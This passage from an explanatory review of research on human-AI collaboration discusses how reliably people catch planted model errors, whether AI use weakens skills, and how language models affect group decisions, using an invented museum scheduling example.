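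Real AI systems may not improve in this way. The two language models in Kong and colleagues' study overlapped to different degrees with the same group of people, which we wouldn't expect from random draws from one pool. An AI also can't use evidence that nobody gives it. If the available evidence ran out before its precision reached 1.10, the AI alone would never overtake Marta working with it.

People can also reduce the overlap by spending their time on things the AI can't find out. If Marta phones the local schools to ask about planned visits, she can add something to even a very good forecast. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train AI systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

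### What the equations leave out

The formula for Marta's error treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, but in many decisions one is worse than the other. The radiologists' recommendations implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed condition, and their patients might weigh the two differently. A more accurate prediction doesn't settle that disagreement. The framework also treats leaving the decision to the AI as an ordinary option, but in many jobs a person has to be accountable for the result.

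The equations describe one person and one AI, not a group discussing a suggestion. A colleague might contribute evidence that neither Marta nor the AI has. But if several colleagues have read the same AI forecast, their agreement may seem more independent than it is.

The equations also leave out dialogue, since the AI supplies one estimate and the person can't ask about it. Someone using a language model can ask what an answer is based on, and a good reply would reveal the overlap. Marta could have asked where the delivery date came from and learned that it came from her own notes. She would have needed to treat the reply with some caution, since a model's explanations can be as unreliable as they were in Chappidi and colleagues' test.

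## How reliably do people catch the model's mistakes?

A human in the loop protects a team from a model's errors only by noticing them. To test how reliably people do this, researchers usually plant errors in the output, or choose questions that the model answers wrongly, and count how many people accept the result. Waiting for errors to turn up is harder, because a good model may make few, and often nobody knows which answers are wrong.

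Such an experiment shows what happens after a model makes a mistake. It can't show how often models make mistakes, because the researchers chose the error rate themselves. To know how many errors will end up in its work, an organisation needs both the share of suggestions that are wrong and the share of those that its staff catch.

### Errors that need understanding

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure beside it for one year and one type of emissions, "according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact written these suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made in earlier work.

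| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Anyone could find the first two kinds of mistake by comparing the suggestion with the table. Finding the third kind required understanding the rules, although these were on every screen. People also rejected good suggestions because they lacked knowledge. Recognising that one figure was correct took some knowledge of how companies count emissions from the electricity they buy, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

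Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion wrong. They let more errors through, apparently to save themselves the work, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no clear difference. The extra step would still do harm in a job where missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct suggestion.

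A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. If people lacked the knowledge they needed, paying them to try harder would not have helped much.

Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so suspicion was unusually helpful. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could do more harm than good.

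### How people work when they miss errors

An organisation can't usually count missed errors, but it might be able to see the habits that go with them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people recruited at two universities. The participants worked with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to include plausible errors, on three tasks:

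- ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, where the model gave a wrong ranking
- summarising a 700-word scientific article, with 11 planted errors
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors such as false admission prices

The researchers scored how much the errors affected each person's final work. They then used software to group stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low scores.

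| Activity | People who accepted more errors | People who accepted fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | No distinctive pattern | Read the task closely before using the model |
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result |
| Using the answer (ranking) | Went back to the model's answer for each item | Read the answer, then finished the ranking on their own |
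| Editing (summary) | Skimmed the page and pasted long passages | Went to particular places in the text and changed them |
| Having doubts (ranking) | Hesitated, questioned the model and then accepted its answer | No distinctive pattern |

Some of these links are almost built into the test, because someone who pastes a whole answer keeps every error in it, whether or not they read it carefully. Participants also had only 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers set the difficulty so that people would need the model's help, so some of the pasting may reflect haste more than trust. The groups were small, and the pattern of hesitating and then accepting came from just nine people.

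People who showed that last pattern apparently suspected a problem, but they asked the model about it, and the model had instructions to defend its errors with convincing reasons. In Spatharioti and colleagues' test of a search tool, by contrast, asking several times led people to accurate figures. Asking again can help when the model's errors vary between answers. But when the model repeats and defends an error, the user may become more confident in the error, so it is safer to check the original article or the museum's own price list.

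### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who can't judge a suggestion can often decline to answer, which tells colleagues that somebody still has to find out. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people still decline when a model offers an answer.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that are largely missing from text on the internet, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. They randomly assigned who had access to the model's advice. The table shows the results when participants were not paid for accuracy.

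| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask for advice. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the effect was much the same.

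Across the last three experiments, people with the AI were right about a third as often as those without it (9.2% compared with 27.5%). They must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right, because only replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would have left the number of right answers unchanged. In experiment 3, about 40% of answers were wrong without the AI and 87% with it. People with the AI were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it in experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence.

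Paying other participants for accuracy helped a little. They gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 3, where a reminder of this appeared before every question, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with the AI. It also raised their share of right answers from 11% to 16%, probably because they asked the AI less often. Even so, under the payment rule, the average person with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

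Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the model was nearly always wrong. This describes the result accurately but is less fair to the participants, who had little reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone who has often received correct answers about films from a model might reasonably expect another.

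The choice of model mattered too. When the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. If people had used one of those models, those who stopped saying "I don't know" might have got more questions right. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

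The experiments show that a wrong suggestion can hide a gap in a team's knowledge. If the registrar at Marta's museum says she doesn't know whether the climate control will be running on Tuesday, somebody will call the technician, but probably not if she confidently repeats a model's answer.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In an invented puzzle of this type, a museum ticket and a guidebook cost €11 together, and the ticket costs €10 more than the guidebook. Many people would say the guidebook costs €1, but the correct answer is 50 cents.

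Participants could choose how much to consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, selected at random, with a short explanation each time. This design is more informative than one in which the AI is always wrong, because it measures the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages, is 0.81 for the last two figures. Researchers usually call a value of 0.8 or more large.

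People consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles, so these figures include many puzzles they solved alone. When they did consult it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they caught about one wrong answer in five. People with AI were more confident than people without it (77% compared with 65%), and those who had faced more wrong answers were not clearly less confident than the rest.

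The 79.8% probably overstates how far people gave up their own judgement. The AI's wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some who "followed" the AI may have reached the wrong answer first and taken its reply as confirmation, as the quiz players did when an agent repeated their mistake. The experiments recorded only people's answers, not their reasoning, so they don't show who did this and who simply deferred to the AI. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it compares people who had AI with people who didn't.

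The same figures also support using AI. If the AI was right on half of the puzzles, people with it solved about 51% on average, more than people without it. If people used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would only need to be right about 36% of the time for them to do better with it. Following advice too readily can therefore still help on average, even though it does serious harm when the advice is wrong.

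The results under time pressure strengthen that argument. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the same limit, people who used the AI at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the AI was set to answer correctly, but only 12.1% when it was set to answer wrongly.

The third experiment tested whether people could do better with more reason to pay attention. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

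| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the AI was set to answer correctly | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the AI was set to answer wrongly | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Payment and feedback together more than doubled the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected. They also raised accuracy by about 22 points on puzzles that people solved without AI, compared with about 15 points on puzzles where the AI was set to answer wrongly. As a result, wrong advice lowered accuracy, relative to having no AI, by about 12 points without payment or feedback and by about 19 points with both. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but it suggests that participants became better at the puzzles in general, not only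 at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Shaw and Nave didn't test payment and feedback separately. The bonus in the emissions study had no clear effect, while the small payments in the film study had some, so feedback may explain much of the effect Shaw and Nave found. The tasks and payments differed too much to be sure. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test rejected more of them, another sign that catching errors depends on ability as well as effort.

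### Does a better AI make people less careful?

If people check an AI's output only when they expect to find errors, improving the AI could make them check less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters. The AI was a skill-prediction program, not a language model, but the recruiters, like people using a language model, could either check its advice or simply follow it.

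Each recruiter assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems: one that was always right, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, and a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their system was. They had 12 practice applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted.

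| | No AI | "Bad" AI | "Good" AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, right decisions | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Recruiters, right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The results of this experiment only partly support the usual account of it, which comes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Mollick's claim that good AI made recruiters lazy and careless, and that they made worse decisions than recruiters with bad AI or none. Recruiters with the good AI were slightly more accurate than those without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. They were one percentage point less accurate than recruiters with the bad AI, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

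The claim that the bad AI led to better decisions is based on a second measure, which also took into account how confident recruiters were in each decision. Recruiters with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Dell'Acqua had planned both measures in advance.

The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite match the usual account either. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a warning about errors makes people more careful than it does that a good AI makes them careless.

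Jason Collins's more basic objection is that recruiters lowered accuracy by overruling the good AI. The AI alone was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. They would have done better by accepting all of its suggestions. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

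He also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the good AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone might have changed how carefully people worked. If so, an employer could get the extra care by describing a good AI more cautiously. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but he is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort.

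His objection is convincing for this task, where the recruiters saw only a short application and had to predict a test score. It is less convincing when a reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, like the cardiologist who found a treatment in the patient's chart. A reviewer who accepts everything then ignores useful information.

### The rarer the errors, the less reason to look

Dell'Acqua also describes the problem mathematically. In a simplified version, a worker values a right decision at 1. Checking a suggestion always reveals the right answer but takes effort that the worker values at *C*. A worker who accepts the suggestion unchecked will be wrong with probability *e*, so checking is worthwhile only if *e* is greater than *C*.

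Let *C* be 0.1. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the worker checks everything and no errors remain. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the worker checks nothing and 5 errors remain in every 100 decisions. The more accurate AI leads to worse final work, even though the worker has behaved sensibly.

To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumed that checking always works, and he expects the same tension without that assumption. But the assumption matters, because the recruiters in his study were right only 72% of the time without AI. Extra effort from them could hardly be relied on to improve on an AI that was right 85% of the time. The dilemma matters most where a careful person can find the errors.

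Evidence that people adjust to an AI's actual error rate is mixed. In the emissions study, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to how people treated the next seven. The recruiters did respond to differences in accuracy, but they had received a description of their AI as well as practice with it. People may respond more to what they hear about a system than to a short run of its answers. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after months in which almost every suggestion is correct.

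How much a drop in attention matters depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share *e* of a model's suggestions are wrong and people catch a share *d* of those errors, then *e* × (1 − *d*) of all suggestions are errors that people miss. The table uses the catch rates for wrong digits (82%) and misapplied rules (31%) in the emissions study, and for wrong puzzle answers (20%). These rates come from different tasks, so the table is only illustrative.

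| Errors in 1,000 suggestions | Get through if people catch 82% | Get through if people catch 31% | Get through if people catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 | 138 | 160 |
| 50 | 9 | about 35 | 40 |
| 10 | about 2 | about 7 | 8 |

Switching to a better model can leave more errors in a team's work if people check it less carefully. For example, if a team replaced a model that makes 200 errors with one that makes 50, but the share that people caught fell from 82% to 20%, 40 errors would get through instead of 36. A very large improvement would outweigh any drop in checking, since a model that made only 10 errors would leave fewer in the work even if people caught none of them.

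The table also shows why it is hard to stay alert. Participants in the emissions study took about 48 seconds to review each of the later tables. At that speed, a reviewer who catches 82% of errors would find one about every five minutes if 200 suggestions in 1,000 were wrong. If only 10 were wrong, finding one would take more than an hour and a half. Few people could stay as careful for that long, and an employer might reasonably ask whether the review is worthwhile.

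Whether people catch enough mistakes depends on how much harm the missed ones do. Eight wrong dates in 1,000 calendar entries are a nuisance, but the same rate of wrong doses in prescriptions could kill someone. It also depends on which kinds of errors remain. If better models eliminate wrong digits before misapplied rules, the remaining errors would be the hardest to notice, and reviewers would catch a smaller share of them even if they paid as much attention as before.

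### Does long use weaken the ability to check?

People need knowledge to catch the harder errors, and they usually gain it by doing the work themselves. A model that does the work for them may therefore weaken their ability to check its output. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested a short version of this process in three experiments with 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

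In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. Some were randomly chosen to have GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the panel disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

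The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
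| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had just used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, which the researchers interpret as giving up sooner, though in the second experiment the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

The second experiment deserves more weight than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed many weak participants without AI, but those with AI could copy enough answers to stay in. The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took before the practice problems, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. Some of the gap in the first experiment was therefore probably due to who remained in each group.

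The remaining difference could have more than one cause. The comparison group had just practiced on 11 problems alone, so people who had used AI may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost any skill. They may also have been annoyed at losing a tool that made the task easy. Liu, Christian and colleagues think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder afterwards. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

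These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so the results can't show what months of use would do. The researchers also tested whether people could solve problems, not whether they could notice mistakes in somebody else's solution. The two skills are surely related, since a person who can't work with fractions will struggle to check them, but a team can't assume they decline at the same rate.

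Some evidence covers longer periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework did worse later. Shaw and Nave mention research on doctors who used AI during endoscopy, an examination with a camera inside the body. The doctors' diagnoses without AI seem to have become worse. The endoscopy study observed doctors at work and didn't randomly assign them to use AI, so something else may have caused the decline. But the doctors' situation is closer to an experienced reviewer's than that of people solving fraction problems for 15 minutes.

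### Ways of using a model that preserve learning

How people used the AI seemed to make a large difference. After the second fractions experiment, 61% of those who had AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or explanations, and 12% said they hadn't used it. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test.

| Use of AI | People | Solved afterwards, alone | Skipped afterwards |
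|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as people who never had AI, while those who asked for answers did clearly worse. This doesn't prove that asking for hints protects people, because participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted hints may have been more interested in learning from the start. The 89% for people who ignored the AI also suggests that the groups differed from the start, since an unused panel on the screen is unlikely to have made them better at fractions.

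Hamsa Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment with high school students. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed to guide them like a tutor partly prevented this. Because the two versions differed in design, the result doesn't depend only on which students wanted to learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support agents also seemed to learn from their assistant, though the agents were handling real conversations and had to decide what to send.

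A model's help therefore doesn't have to weaken people's skills, but people who use it mainly to avoid a task get little practice at that task. For someone like Marta, this matters most for the parts of a schedule she will later have to check. She loses little by letting a model format the dates, but if it always works out which jobs depend on which, she may gradually become worse at noticing when it has put them in the wrong order.

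## What changes in a group when a language model joins it?

If Marta becomes worse at noticing mistakes in a schedule, her colleagues may still notice them. That depends on how well they understand one another's work and how freely they speak up, and a language model can affect both. Experiments with groups are much rarer than experiments that pair one person with one model. The group experiments suggest that a model can help members pool what they know, but that consulting it is a poor substitute for listening to a colleague.

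### Common ground and repair

People who work together constantly check that they mean the same thing. If the carpenter says "the big one" needs a stronger hook, the registrar may ask whether he means the harbour scene, and he may answer that he means the portrait. Researchers call noticing and fixing a misunderstanding "repair". The exchange takes a few seconds and adds to the pair's common ground. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan defined grounding as the process by which people reach enough mutual understanding for their current purpose.

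A model that has no record of the conversation can't tell what "the big one" refers to. It may still give a complete and confident answer about the wrong painting, and the person then has to work out what went wrong. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* that this is why working with a model so often disappoints. They interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies, and they distinguish three ways of working by who has to repair misunderstandings.

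In one-shot assistance, a person makes a request and corrects the result afterwards, which is good enough for a summary. In weak collaboration, the person goes back and forth with the model, adding context and rewording requests. The person still has to find nearly every misunderstanding, even though the exchange looks like teamwork. In grounded collaboration, the system helps find misunderstandings by stating its assumptions and asking for clarification. Teams try to get closer to this by narrowing the task, asking the model to restate what it has been told, and agreeing in advance how to undo mistakes.

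This short conference paper proposes a framework, and nobody has yet measured whether these habits lead to better work. It also mainly concerns one person and a model. In a group, a colleague who receives the finished text also can't tell which misunderstandings the sender has already corrected.

### One model between two people, or one each

For *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) watched 18 pairs of software professionals design an app for finding bicycle parking on a university campus. The pairs worked over video calls for up to 90 minutes. Each person could choose whether to use a chat window connected to GPT-3.5, and two pairs made no real use of it.

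Ten of the other 16 pairs mainly shared one conversation with the model. One partner typed, usually while sharing the screen, and both discussed what to ask and how to interpret the answer. Jackson and colleagues found that this helped the partners understand the design in the same way, because both had seen every request and every reply.

In six pairs, the partners mainly used separate conversations with the model. One of these pairs had the model produce the entire design, and both partners began with similar requests. Their designs soon diverged because the model's answers vary and each new request built on a different conversation history. Jackson and colleagues call this "context drift". The pair solved it by letting one partner do all the typing. Another pair split up the work and later had to negotiate to make their parts fit together.

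Separate conversations also let partners compare different answers, and one pair typed similar requests into both windows to do this. Only three pairs looked for alternatives at all, and several settled early on the first design that appealed to them. Sharing a conversation may make settling early more likely, since the partners see only one proposal.

The study can't settle which arrangement is better because the pairs chose for themselves how to work and nobody scored their designs. The sessions, held between September 2023 and February 2024, also used a model that is now very old. Newer tools can give a whole team access to one conversation, which removes some of the inconvenience but not the drift when two people prefer to ask separately.

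### Two suggestions for one painting

An invented scene from Marta's museum shows how drift can arise when neither model has made a mistake. The carpenter will paint a new display wall on Monday morning, and the largest picture will hang on it. He asks a model when to hang the picture and mentions that the lift rental ends on Wednesday. The model suggests Wednesday. The registrar asks her model the same question and pastes in the lender's contract, which requires 72 hours between painting a wall and hanging a picture on it. Her model suggests Thursday.

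Each model's answer is right given what it was told, so the registrar and the carpenter would gain little by arguing about which model is better or asking one to judge the other's answer. It helps more to explain to each other what they told the models. The registrar then learns about the lift, and the carpenter learns about the contract. They can either keep the lift for another day or paint the wall on Sunday, and they decide to keep the lift. They put both facts and the reason for their decision into the shared schedule, so that nobody later moves the picture back to Wednesday to save money.

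The disagreement was useful here because it revealed that each of them lacked a fact. If they had shared the carpenter's conversation from the start, they would have received one answer, agreed on it and broken the lender's rule. A shared conversation that included the contract would have been better than the disagreement, so sharing a model helps only if people also share what they know.

### A model that mediates

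Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, propose that a model should mediate between the members of a team instead of serving each one alone. This is a position paper and doesn't test the idea. Its main example is a research team that interprets interviews with disabled people. If one researcher accepts a model's summary without checking it, the whole team can come to believe a mistake in it, and a rare experience may disappear from the analysis.

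Wang and Kuang want every theme a model proposes to link back to the quotations behind it, so that the whole team can inspect the same evidence. Teams should also be able to choose the stages at which the model may contribute. The system should point out where colleagues have read a passage differently, and it should routinely raise objections, so that no junior member has to risk disagreeing.

They acknowledge that a model that chooses which disagreements to raise is arguably already interpreting the data. More than 400 qualitative researchers have backed a statement rejecting generative AI for some kinds of interpretive work on those grounds.

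Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of the general idea in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Everyone saw four ratings of each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. The right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person's own information pointed to a different one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups often fail at it because they keep discussing what everybody already knows.

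A third of the groups had no help. In another third, each member received private messages from a model, and in the rest, one model wrote to the whole group. The model, GPT-5, had access only to the conversation, not to the ratings or the right answer. After new messages arrived, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for a neglected option. It then sent the kind of message with the highest score, if that score was above 70 out of 100.

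| | No model | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the right candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Hidden ratings of the right candidate that came up, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The success rate rose from 33% to 57%, a large gain given that the model couldn't have known the answer. Some of the gain may reflect easier agreement more than better judgement, because a group counted as successful only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously overall. They also sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Even the groups that shared the most hidden ratings mentioned fewer than half of them.

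Private messages worked as well as public ones, which seems to count against Wang and Kuang's view that the group should see what the model contributes. But these private assistants all read the same group chat, while in the software study's separate conversations each model had only what one partner had typed. The model's access to the whole discussion may matter more than whether everyone sees its replies.

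People preferred the public version and rated it higher on seven of eight questions. One participant who received private messages disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member". That is a reasonable complaint, since you can't build on a message if you don't know whether your colleagues have seen it.

Córdova and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model led groups to share more information without reliably improving their decisions, so the gain in accuracy needs to be replicated. They also didn't compare the model with a trained human facilitator. Their system leaves the wording and the choice to the group's members, unlike a consensus generator, which drafts a joint statement.

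### Playing devil's advocate for a junior colleague

The strangers in that experiment were equals, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups with a hierarchy in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They formed 24 four-person groups in South Korea and randomly made three members of each "seniors" and one a "junior". The groups chose a new team leader and a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus.

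Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a model based on GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In the other half, the model did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. This channel, which the seniors didn't know about, was meant to let the junior disagree without being identified.

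| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel worse. Interviews suggest this was partly because juniors could watch others dismiss their ideas but couldn't defend them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the model's next turn and follow two conversations at once, which may have contributed to the decline.

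The model's own counterarguments worked better. Juniors were more satisfied, and some felt less alone in disagreeing, but the groups still followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so we can't tell whether the decisions improved, and only twelve juniors experienced each version. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a model can take over the risk of dissent. People may discount an objection because it comes from a machine, even when a colleague wrote it.

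This also fits the devil's advocate experiment in Chappidi and colleagues' review, where arguing against the majority did little to improve the group's use of AI advice. The facilitator in the hiring task argued for neglected options, but it also summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members. Nobody tested these behaviours separately, so we can't credit its success to the counterarguments.

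### When the model takes a colleague's place

At Procter & Gamble, the model joined existing pairs. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) instead randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either another person or an AI agent. Partners shared a chat and a workspace, and had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, built on GPT-4o, could write messages, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only a person could submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

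People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people working with another person, and a larger share of those messages concerned the task. Human pairs spent more of their conversation on encouragement, apologies and getting to know each other. People with an AI partner also worked more like editors giving instructions. They made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs.

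People working with an agent produced 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner, roughly 5.8 against 3.8. Two people together still made more than one person and an agent, about 7.7 to 5.8, but this took two people's time. Raters scored the agent teams' text 0.32 points higher than the human teams' on a seven-point scale, and their pictures 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did equally well.

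The agent teams' text was also more alike, as in the experiments on ideas, and people who left more of the writing to the agent produced more typical text. Friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human pairs, but not in pairs with an agent. These last two findings are correlations, because people chose how much to delegate and how to talk. They don't show that small talk wastes time, since it seems to help when the partner is a person. A 40-minute task between strangers also can't show what a team loses over a year if its members mostly talk to software.

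The experiment shows that replacing a colleague with an agent changes the work itself as well as the amount of it. Two people who disagree about a picture have to persuade each other, which may be why the human pairs chose better pictures. The experiment had no participants who worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent added.

### Do groups catch errors or share them?

A common argument for group review is that somebody will notice what the others miss. In the emissions study, individuals caught 31% of the errors that could be caught only by understanding the rules. If three people checked the same figure and their chances of noticing an error were unrelated, together they would catch about 67% of those errors (1 − 0.69³). If all three missed the same errors because they lacked the same knowledge, they would still catch only 31%. The opposing argument is that a shared model pushes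 a group towards the second case, because everyone starts from the same wrong answer.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues report a small test in which master's students solved 19 logic puzzles, individually or in groups of four, with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers wrote the AI's answers and made 13 right and six wrong. The first nine were correct, which encouraged people to trust the AI. Everyone got the same wrong answers, as they would from a shared model.

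| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Simulated AI | 68% |
| Individuals with the AI | 69% |
| Groups that discussed first, then saw the AI's answer | 75% |
| Groups that saw the AI's answer first, then discussed | 79% |

The groups in the last row averaged 15 right answers out of 19. The AI got 13, so the groups must have corrected at least two of its six mistakes on average. Groups were also less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for a wrong one. These results support the claim that groups catch errors, but not strongly, because the paper reports only six groups (though its statistics fit seven) and neither kind of group was clearly better than the AI alone.

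In a study by Natali and colleagues, groups that talked before seeing any advice made fewer errors after discussion, but errors fell more after the AI's advice. Combining the members' individual answers gave 38 errors in 76. Discussion reduced this to 32, and the AI's advice, with another minute to talk, reduced it to 19, even though the AI was wrong on almost a third of the puzzles. These figures conflict with the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does.

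*AI, Take the Wheel* found a similar pattern on a larger scale among quiz teams, which kept 98% of the right answers they had started with. The reason teams gave most often for revising an answer was that their two agents agreed. Relying on agreement in this way leaves a group open to correlation neglect when its members have all consulted the same model.

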